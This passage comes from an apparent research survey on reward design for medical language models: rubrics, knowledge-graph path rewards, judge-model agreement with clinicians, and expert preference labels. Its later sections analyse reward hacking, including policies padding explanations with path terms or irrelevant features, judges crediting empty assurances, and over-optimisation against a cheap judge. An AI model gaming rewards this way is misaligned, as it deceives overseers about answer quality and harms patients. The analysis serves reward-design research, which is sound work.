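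The ranking depends on whether the warning signs weigh more than the two optional items together. If four optional items favoured answer B, even the first set of weights would reverse the ranking, since 4 × 0.3 is more than 1.0. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) identifies this as a general problem with equal weights, which let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one and overlapping criteria reward the same thing repeatedly.

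Under *implicit aggregation*, the judge model reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights, but the balance between criteria then depends on the judge model.

### Who writes the criteria?

Language models write many of the criteria in these "expert" rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write them for about 20,000 medical questions, using reference answers in place of an expert's guidance. K2V's checklists also came from a language model.

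Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of criteria by training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and testing it on 1,000 others. The rubric rows in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| The same, with a reference answer | 31.7 |
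| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 percentage points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. Most of the improvement over a plain score therefore came from the information in the reference answer. The 1.1-point gap between the human-written rubrics and the best model-written ones could easily be due to chance. The test somewhat favours rubrics because it also scores answers against criteria and uses the same judge model as training.

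Experts can also explain their judgements on a few examples and let others write the criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and say why each one worked or failed. The reasons became four weighted criteria, including whether the query kept the user's intent and the important names. Before training, the team checked the judge model's scores against held-out expert grades.

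The reward combines these criteria with a program's score for the search results. Rewards differed within 44% of the groups of sampled queries, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO could learn from many more questions. One measure of search success rose by up to 6%. The method still needs an answer key, because the program identifies useful passages by looking for a known answer in them.

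### Rubrics against reward models

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with judge scores, while *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares them with reward models trained on preference labels. Given answers of varying quality, Qwen2.5-72B wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions and weighted each item from 0 to 100. The same model then scored new answers on each item, with help from a program for items such as word counts. In each pair, the answer with the higher weighted score was treated as the better one, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was then trained on the pairs with DPO.

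The table compares this with DPO on pairs ranked by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The first three tests measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two cover general requests.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, mean of four scores | 77.3 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
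| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists did best on all three tests of detailed instructions and improved every score in the table. Skywork did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad. Checklists work well when a user has stated what the answer should contain, but preference labels seem to capture other qualities that people like. Checklists identified the safer of two answers with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. None of these tests measures specialist knowledge.

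### Weights as a prior

Experts may know roughly how much a criterion matters but not its exact weight. They can express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible weights, which is then updated with a few preference labels.

Suppose two answers differ in only one respect. One lists the warning signs and the other explains how the infection spreads. If these criteria add $w_s$ and $w_e$ to the reward, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a physician prefers the warning signs as

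$$p = \sigma(w_s - w_e), \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_s - w_e = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An expert expects physicians to prefer the warning signs 80% of the time, and is as confident as if ten earlier labels had split 8 to 2. A Beta(8, 2) distribution expresses this belief. After $n$ new labels, $k$ of them for the warning signs, the updated estimate of $p$ is

$$\hat p = \frac{8+k}{10+n}$$

The last two columns give the difference in weights, $w_s - w_e$, for the estimated $p$.

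| New labels for the warning signs | Estimate of $p$ with the prior | Difference with the prior | Difference from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None collected | 0.80 | 1.39 | – |
| 2 of 5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| 40 of 100 | 0.44 | −0.26 | −0.41 |

Without the prior, five labels would give the explanation more weight than the warning signs. With the prior, they only narrow the warning signs' lead, but a hundred labels with the same split put the explanation ahead. An expert ten times as confident, with a Beta(80, 20) prior, would still give the warning signs more weight after those hundred labels. A prior therefore reduces the number of labels needed if the expert is right, but increases it if the expert is confidently wrong.

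Existing methods use simpler versions of this idea. Bansal and colleagues fix the relative weight of their two reward terms in advance. *MetaRubric* (2026) changes the weights of groups of criteria in response to the policy's errors while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), on coding agents, warns that weights assigned by a model can overemphasise secondary behaviour. It refits the weights so that the rubric ranks past attempts in the same order as their actual results. This requires known results, which are seldom available for medical advice.

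### Are the criteria complete?

A rubric can reward only what its writers thought to include. Longer lists of criteria help somewhat. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, a model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench, compared with 34.9% for one trained with the essential criteria alone. A single generic list for all questions worked less well than criteria written for each question.

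Rubrics usually lack criteria against bad content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something. Only 8.6% was on criteria that require an answer to avoid something or that check whether its content is true. After a model was trained on medical questions, judges with the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and less concise.

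Criteria can also penalise errors. *ConRub-Med* (2026) deducts points when an answer gets a criterion's content wrong, instead of treating it like an omission. This raised the average score on medical tests from 49.3 to 51.5 and shortened the answers. The method can't catch errors on subjects that no criterion covers.

### Do the weights express the right trade-offs?

The evidence that carefully chosen weights help is weak. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels, the HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), one criterion can also influence the total more than another when their weights are equal, because a judge may separate good answers from bad ones by many points on the first and only a few on the second.

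A larger problem is that adding up criteria lets easy ones make up for a missing essential one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a summed medical rubric. Its score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which ask whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Reweighting the rubric left the second score at 25.3. Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, raised it to 34.9. The reward for groups $I_1,\ldots,I_K$ is

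$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W_k$ is the group's total weight.

In the enteritis example, one group could contain the diagnosis, the warning signs and the advice on antibiotics. Answer A would earn all of this group's points and none of the other's, giving it a reward of 0.69. Answer B would earn 0.31. With the same weights, the gap between the two rewards would grow from 0.10 to 0.38.

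Having the judge score the whole list at once worked about as well as grouping, with a score of 36.7. Every version scored far below the untrained model's 54.1, so grouping only partly solves the problem. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead proposes a graph of the dependencies between criteria, because a plain sum ignores them.

### Do experts agree on the rules?

Written rules can remove disagreements caused by vague instructions. When Mu and colleagues' annotators ranked answers about self-harm, some favoured those with a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. A rule can settle this once, but Mu and colleagues assume that the people responsible have already agreed on a policy.

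Experts can agree on a criterion's wording and still disagree about particular answers. The physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas's study sometimes disagreed even when they used the same written criterion. A rubric can also present one person's choice as a requirement. In an example from Gunjal and colleagues, a patient has dangerously acidic blood, and the reference answer recommends about 150 units of bicarbonate over four hours. The rubric makes that dose an essential criterion, so a physician with good reasons for another dose would lose credit.

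### Does the judge apply the text as meant?

The same bicarbonate rubric has a pitfall titled "Avoid Overcorrection Risk", but its description is of an answer that "does not mention the risks". Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls so that meeting them earns points, so a judge that followed this description literally would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

Even when the wording is clear, judge models differ greatly in accuracy. Mu and colleagues' smallest judge model classified 43.8% of statements correctly, and their largest classified 93.6% correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%.

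Mahmoud and colleagues also examined wrongly awarded credit in their training runs. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as by naming one of two required warning signs. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the answer did not state, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. *MetaRubric* found that judges may give high marks for empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

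Judges still do better with a rubric than when asked only for an overall score. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of several sizes on pairs of answers, one approved by a medical practitioner and the other an altered version of it. With a rubric, every judge chose the approved answer more often, and the smaller ones improved most. *RAR^2* (2026) also measures how reliable each criterion is by separating real differences between answers from the variation when a judge scores the same answer again.

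## How closely do these rewards agree with expert judgement?

A reward can agree with experts in three ways: it may rank answers as experts would, training on it may raise a model's benchmark score, or experts may prefer the trained model's answers to the original's. Papers often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. For the sick child, a reward that checks only the diagnosis ranks "enteritis" above "migraine", as a doctor would, and training on it could make a model's diagnoses more accurate. A doctor might still prefer the original model if the trained one no longer tells parents when to seek urgent care.

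Most of the studies described so far report benchmark scores. RLKGF measures accuracy against recorded diagnoses, *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* uses questions made from its own graph, and *Lung-R1* relies mainly on judge models that compare answers with reference diagnoses. Gunjal and colleagues also tested how well their rewards rank answers, using pairs in which a practitioner had approved one answer. For *ConRub-Med*, two medical experts rated the criteria without knowing their source and found the ones from its consensus method more clinically relevant than those from a single model. The team tested the trained model only on benchmarks.

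### Judging paths through UMLS

Khatwani and colleagues asked whether a language model can learn to judge paths through a medical graph, as a reward model would. Checking a path, they reasoned, should be easier than finding one. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on five tasks, each of which starts with a patient's progress note:

- choose the one correct path out of two
- choose the one correct path out of ten
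- find every correct path out of ten
- predict the next hop of an unfinished path
- complete an unfinished path

The score is ROUGE-1, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words the output shares with the correct answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly taught the models the form of one task. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on choosing one path out of ten, its score on that task rose from 19 to 53, but its score on choosing one out of two fell from 79 to 34. Training on the choice between two paths also lowered the score on that choice, from 79 to 75. On the two tasks of extending a path, no version scored as high as 20.

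The team then compared eight training methods on the choice out of ten:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 4.8 | 27.0 |
| SFT | 52.9 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Weighted average of two SFT models | 63.2 | 4.7 | 23.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 15.9 | 29.4 | 18.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 85.0 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| SFT on explanations, then GRPO (RM-R1) | 46.3 | 5.7 | 20.6 |
| Average of the RM-R1 and SFT models (DogeRM) | 40.7 | 5.6 | 19.8 |
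| SFT on choices and explanations as separate tasks (DSS) | 59.5 | 73.7 | 84.3 |
| DSS, then GRPO | 59.7 | 77.2 | 84.4 |

Each of the three models scored at least 77 with some method, but no single method did this for all of them. Khatwani and colleagues write that DSS followed by GRPO was best for every model, but their table shows SFT followed by GRPO ahead by 25 points for Qwen2.5-7B. For the other two models, the large improvement came with DSS, which used explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, so these models learned from o3-mini's reasoning as well as from the graph.

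The next test was whether models that judge paths well also make better diagnoses. The models summarised the diagnoses in 237 progress notes and answered 251 diagnostic questions from MedQA. The summaries were scored by ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account.

| Task and training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, no training | 21.1 | 5.7 | 22.5 |
| Summaries, SFT on summaries | 22.7 | 22.2 | 20.7 |
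| Summaries, best path-trained version | 21.7 | 19.5 | 22.2 |
| MedQA, no training | 63.7 | 44.2 | 31.1 |
| MedQA, SFT on MedQA | 63.3 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| MedQA, best path-trained version | 64.9 | 57.0 | 43.4 |

The version of Qwen2.5-7B that scored 85 at choosing paths scored only 13.0 on summaries, well below the untrained model. Path training helped Qwen3-8B on both tasks, but that model started with a summary score of only 5.7, so it may have learned mainly to answer in the expected form. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered about three more questions correctly, and Gemma gained 12 points but did better with ordinary SFT.

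A judge model also rated the summaries on a scale that clinicians had validated. Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly, from 2.68 to 2.79, while the other two models got worse. Khatwani and colleagues credit GRPO for the improvement, but according to their table it came from the average of two SFT models.

The labels may explain some of this weak transfer. A path counted as correct if it reached a recorded diagnosis within two hops, whether or not it explained anything. One "correct" path goes from "elevated K" (high blood potassium) through an entry for chronic kidney disease to "K excess", another name for the same finding. A sound path counted as wrong if the doctor had not recorded the diagnosis it reached. When a model completed the potassium path with "hyperkalemia", the medical term for high blood potassium, it got no credit under the word-matching score.

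*Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, 2025) reports that a single physician chose the graph's 107 relations from 270, so the expert judgement built into it was narrow. The results show that models can learn to recognise paths in the graph, but not that they judge reasoning as physicians do.

### Comparing judges with clinicians

HealthBench directly compares its judge model, GPT-4.1, with physicians in deciding whether answers meet written criteria. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, HealthBench's developers report 55% to 75% agreement both between pairs of physicians and between physicians and the judge. The judge's macro F1, which averages its performance on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 0.709. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro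 F1 of only 0.44.

For the same reason, raw agreement makes physicians look more consistent than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, most of which had two graders. Two graders who each randomly answered "met" 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

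A judge model that matches this level is about as good as a single physician, but its errors may do more harm in training. Physicians' disagreements depend mostly on the particular case, so a panel's majority vote removes many individual errors. A judge model keeps the same biases through thousands of training steps, and the policy can adapt to them.

Agreement also varies by criterion. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model's preferences between medical answers with clinicians' preferences. On 576 pairs where all the clinicians agreed, kappa was 0.58. It was between 0.57 and 0.61 for qualities such as clarity and clinical soundness, but only 0.31 for safety, where clinicians agreed with one another no better than the judge agreed with them. The overall figure would be lower in ordinary use, because it leaves out the pairs on which clinicians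 were split.

### Errors in the steps of reasoning

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *MedPRMBench* of reasoning that invents a blood test result but still reaches the right diagnosis, an immature teratoma. To test whether models notice such errors, the team had language models insert 14 kinds of error into correct reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. On a subset labelled twice, physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps (kappa 0.69).

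The best general model, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4 on the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. A model can detect most errors by rejecting nearly every step. QwQ-32B found 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones, so using it as a reward would penalize good and bad reasoning almost equally.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark's own data scored 86.6. It found 97.5% of numerical errors but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as a test that should come before a treatment. Checking claims against a graph would probably miss these omissions too, because a deleted step leaves no claim in the text to check.

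With physicians' review of the training data, the trained model found 76.7% of the wrong steps, compared with 70.1% without it, and falsely flagged errors in 2.1% of fully correct solutions, compared with 5.6%.

The benchmark may still overstate agreement with physicians. The team accepted physicians' corrections only if at least two of three language models agreed with them, and dropped the 1,600 cases that did not meet this condition. This removed many of the cases in which physicians and models disagree. The errors are also artificial, and the trained model learned from errors made in the same way.

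The trained model could recognise wrong steps but was not good at choosing answers. When it picked one of 64 answers by itself, it did worse than a simple majority vote in five of six comparisons. Using its scores to weight the votes improved accuracy by 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points.

### Matching clinicians' reasons

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MedCaseReasoning*, compare a model's reasoning with the reasons clinicians gave in published case reports. For a case $i$ with a set of clinicians' reasons $R_i$ and a set of reasons $T_i$ in the model's reasoning, the score is

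$$c_i = \frac{|R_i \cap T_i|}{|R_i|}$$

If a report gives three reasons for ruling out other diagnoses and the model mentions two, the model scores 0.67. The judge model, o4-mini, matches the model's reasons to those in the report, and a physician agreed with 84 of 89 decisions. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the models whose reasoning was available, mentioned 64% of the clinicians' reasons on average.

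MedReason-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on explanations built with a knowledge graph, diagnosed 24.8% of the cases correctly at the first attempt, compared with 16.1% for the original Llama. But it mentioned fewer of the clinicians' reasons, 40.7% compared with 45.1%. The graph-based explanations seem to have improved the model's diagnoses without making its reasoning more like a clinician's. SFT on reasoning from the case reports then raised MedReason-8B's diagnostic accuracy to 30.3% and the share of clinicians' reasons it mentioned to 52.2%.

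As a reward, this score would have the same weakness as the path coverage in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, because it doesn't penalize false or irrelevant reasons. Models with longer reasoning scored higher, with a correlation of 0.79. A case report may also leave out good reasons that its authors considered obvious.

Comparing the structure of reasoning may not work any better. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* turned 750 pieces of diagnostic reasoning from five models into graphs. When two models both diagnosed a case correctly, their graphs were about as similar as when both got it wrong. A reward for producing a typical graph could therefore fail to distinguish correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

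### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Training can raise a benchmark score even if the reward contains no information. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment mentioned earlier (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three-quarters of the MATH-500 gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards give right and wrong answers the same average advantage, zero, so one would expect no systematic improvement.

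Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much each update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training would then reinforce what the model already tends to do. This model often wrote out its reasoning as code without running it, and answers written this way tended to be correct. Random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which had no similarly useful tendency to reinforce.

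Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found signs that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The model never did so on a newer benchmark. Part of the apparent gain also came from the chat template used in testing, which had lowered the model's score before training. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems.

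Memorisation does not explain every case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also obtained gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ models. They calculate that clipping is too weak to teach a model anything directly, although it makes the model's answers less varied. They explain the gains by arguing that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. For example, if a coin toss decides whether to reward each of eight answers, it rewards an average of three wrong answers when six are wrong, but only 0.5 when one is wrong.

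In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two versions of OLMo 2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from early in the next stage, which uses more carefully selected data. When both were trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version gained 13.7. Since the rewarded mistakes were identical, the difference must come from what each version had already learned.

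The prompt also affects accuracy. When the team replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

These gains are unreliable, which helps reconcile them with the failures on clean arithmetic. In one set of 16 runs, the best run raised the later OLMo version from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Reporting only the best run would make a useless reward appear to produce a large improvement. This is a reason for caution about studies that seem to report one run per reward, such as *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*.

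*Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families of models and including random rewards as a control. For a graph reward, the closest equivalent to a random reward is the shuffled graph that Syed used in the gridworld. RLKGF's comparison with AI labels is a partial control, because both kinds of training can teach a model the required format. But the comparison can't show how much of the remaining gain depends on the graph's particular links.

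### What experts think of the trained models

*ResidencyRL* (2026) trains a model in simulated clinical settings. Clinicians compared its answers with those of the original model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of 97 cases and the original in 10.3%. The score on a clinical rubric also rose, from 3.93 to 4.43, in line with the clinicians' preferences. This is the most direct evidence that automated training can produce answers clinicians prefer, but it does not show whether training on clinicians' own preference labels would have improved the model more.

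A higher benchmark score does not always mean that judges prefer a model's answers. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained six models by SFT on a teacher model's medical answers. All six scored higher on HealthBench, mainly because their answers were more complete, but four got worse at communication. The largest model gained 9.9 points, or 4.6 after adjusting for length. Judges rated the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM model level with its original version in overall preference, and it won only 40.3% of comparisons averaged over five clinical criteria.

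These preferences came from judge models, whose judgements were compared with clinicians' on other answers. They still illustrate that a model can satisfy more criteria without giving a better answer.

### What human labels add

A person comparing two answers reacts to everything in them, including tone and organization. A parent may prefer a calm explanation to an alarming list of complications, even if every item is true. A physician may mark down an answer that covers twelve causes of fever but hides the likely one in the middle. Knowledge graphs contain no facts about these qualities, and a rubric may leave them out.

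Many medical criteria are matters of judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's shared criteria, and by majority vote 70% were about what a good answer *should* do rather than about facts or procedures. The models' classifications differed considerably, so this share is approximate. Physicians disagreed more often about criteria worded this way. They disagreed most often about whether an answer had asked for enough context (30% of cases), and in 26% of cases about whether it had handled an emergency referral properly.

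Preference labels also record how divided people are. If 60% of physicians prefer an answer that recommends waiting a day and 40% prefer one that recommends an immediate visit, the difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A unanimous panel would produce a much larger difference, whereas a rule that rewards recommending waiting produces the same difference in both cases.

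This advantage depends on collecting several labels per case and choosing the judges fairly. Even then, labels can't be used to decide whose values should count, and training on their average favours the majority.

### Mixing sources and using a few expert labels

Several methods already combine sources of reward. KLCF and OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, both include a reward model trained on preference labels. *Lung-R1* gives half the weight to matching the reference diagnosis and half to two checks against its graph. Because these scores are added, a wrong diagnosis that earns nothing for correctness can still get 0.5 for well-supported reasoning, as much as a perfect diagnosis with no support. Counting the reasoning only when the diagnosis is right, as K2V does with its answers, would avoid this.

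Experts can also correct criteria instead of labelling answers. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians edited automatically drafted rubrics for 7,034 questions. Training on the edited rubrics worked better than training on the drafts, especially on HealthBench. The team then extracted general principles from the edits and used them to generate new rubrics. These worked about as well as the physicians' versions on the same questions, and the team extended the method to another 16,872 queries from real users. One round of expert work can therefore guide training on many more questions, but any preference the physicians shared also carries over to those questions.

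A smaller set of labels is at least enough to check a reward. If a judge agrees with physicians on 85% of answers, 400 independent labels are enough to estimate that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. At the rates in Geng and colleagues' study, collecting them would take 200 hours of physicians' time and cost $1,600.

Such labels can also correct the estimate of how often the policy is right. The verifier formula given earlier, $q = f + Ja$, can be rearranged as

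$$a = \frac{q - f}{J}$$

Suppose the labels show that a judge accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, so $J$ is 0.7. If 62% of the policy's answers pass, about 60% of all its answers are good. Applying the same correction to every reward would not change training under GRPO, because the algorithm removes any constant and rescales the rest. The labels can improve training only if they show *which* answers the judge gets wrong.

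The check also needs repeating as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Adding more judge models is a poor substitute for new human labels, since nine leading judges in another study made such similar errors that they were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

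Ideally, a developer would send only the difficult cases to experts, but these are hard to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physician disagreement from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best predictor ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, where 50% is chance. Predictions from a numerical representation of the full text were no better than chance. A developer could instead send experts the answers on which a graph and a judge model disagree, plus a random sample to catch errors that both make.

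## How do models game these rewards, and which defences help?

A reward can match expert judgements on nearly every answer a model writes before training and still fail once the model trains on it. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, including those the reward overrates most. A fixed reward overrates the same answers throughout training, so the model can keep using any trick that earns it a high score.

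A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If training subtracts a drift penalty with weight $\beta$, the policy with the highest average reward is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 999 of every 1,000 answers from the starting model are ordinary and earn 1, while one is padded and wrongly earns 2. A check of the starting model's answers would find the reward right 99.9% of the time. The best policy pads 0.7% of its answers at $\beta = 0.5$, 13% at $\beta = 0.2$, and 96% at $\beta = 0.1$. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

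Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one learned reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people and optimised against other reward models. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as *over-optimisation*.

Training on rubrics can also raise the training judge's score while another judge's score falls. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also scored the policy on a separate set of difficult medical questions. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not explain this divergence, though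 one whose errors changed with the policy could. Claude's scores are also imperfect, but the policy's answers had become more alike and more formulaic, which also suggests gaming.

### Naming a path without following it

The coverage reward in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Under its formula, a wrong answer whose reasoning names every entity on the path gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer that names none gets 0.1. Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question, so if they drew this pair, GRPO would give the wrong answer an advantage of 1 and the right one −1, and training would make the wrong answer more likely.

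Such reversals should be rare. Being right is worth 1.1 points, and coverage alone can earn at most 1.2. On a path of up to 24 words, a wrong answer can outscore a right one only if the right one uses fewer than two of the path's words and the wrong one's coverage is higher by more than two-thirds. The policy has already learned to imitate explanations that follow the path, so its right answers should rarely use so few of the path's words.

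Coverage matters more often when both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong, because it alone then decides which one training favours. After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 71% of the test questions correctly. At that accuracy, at most 41% of pairs (2 × 0.71 × 0.29) contain one right and one wrong answer. In the remaining pairs, at least 59% of the total, one extra path word is enough to give an answer an advantage of 1, whether or not it helps the explanation.

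Kansal and Jha do not report that any of this happened, though they describe reward hacking for two other rewards they tried, one for signs of orderly thought and one for similarity to another model's explanation. Training on coverage alone gave nearly the same accuracy as training on whether answers were correct, so the policy had not learned to list medical terms and guess. But a policy can pad its correct answers without losing accuracy, and the paper does not say how many entities the policy named during training. The paper's repetition penalty would not stop a policy from listing ten diseases once each.

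### A test where padding is measurable

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models on a task where a program can measure padding exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request from a software agent, and the model has to cite the features of the request that caused the decision. Each request has ten features and there are 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features matter in each case.

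The true score balances recall, the share of the relevant features that the policy cites, against precision, the share of the cited features that are relevant. If three of ten features decide a case and the policy cites all ten, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.3 and its true score is 0.46. A reward based on recall alone, as path coverage essentially is, gives this answer the maximum score.

The table shows one run per reward with Qwen3-4B, which had a true score of 0.731 before this training.

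| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited, start to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 |
| Whether the decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| True score, with 15% random errors in reading each feature | 0.678 | 5.8 to 4.3 |
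| True score, with Claude Haiku reading the explanation | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

Only the two rewards that ignore precision led to padding. On requests from rule sets the policy had not trained on, the recall reward was 0.974, while the true score had fallen to 0.692. The reward with random errors did about as much harm, but it ended training at only 0.515, so a developer would have noticed the problem.

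The padding did not make the explanations longer. In the recall run they shrank from about 70 words to 60, so a length penalty would have missed it. The padding also carried over to real access policies with unfamiliar features. The model trained on the second padding reward cited nearly every feature and got the highest overall score of any version, because most of the features happened to be relevant there.

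When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other software and a second model, padding appeared again, but the loss was smaller. Relative to training on the true score, the second padding reward led to a loss of 0.218 in the original setup and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. Padding is also easier in this task than in medicine, because the policy can cite all ten features, whereas a medical policy must pick the terms on a hidden path from among thousands.

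### Paying for the path only when the answer is right

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, changed the coverage reward in ways that remove the reversal. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The path term counts only if the answer is right, which is the answer gating that K2V uses, and it can't exceed 0.8. For a path with four words, the two formulas give these rewards:

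| Answer | Kansal and Jha | Stephen and Jha |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no path words | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Right, two path words | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Right, all four path words | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Wrong, no path words | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, all four path words | 0.5 | −1.0 |

A wrong answer can no longer score higher than a right one. Padding a right answer still raises its reward until the answer names 62.5% of the path's words, where the cap takes effect. Stephen and Jha also subtract up to 1 point for very long answers, because they think policies often fail by writing at length and mentioning path words by chance.

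Accuracy on questions of three to five hops rose from 87.3% after SFT to 89.5% with this reward. The only comparison is between the full reward and SFT, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the gate, the cap or the length penalty. The best evidence for gating is still the K2V experiment by Yuan and colleagues, where removing the gate lowered scores by 8 points on average.

The gate doesn't ensure that the reasoning follows the path. Stephen and Jha describe one correct answer as following a path from interneurons (local nerve cells) to the cerebellum to voluntary movement. But the printed reasoning mentions neither interneurons nor the cerebellum, and reaches the answer by ruling out the other options.

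### Easy claims and invented search results

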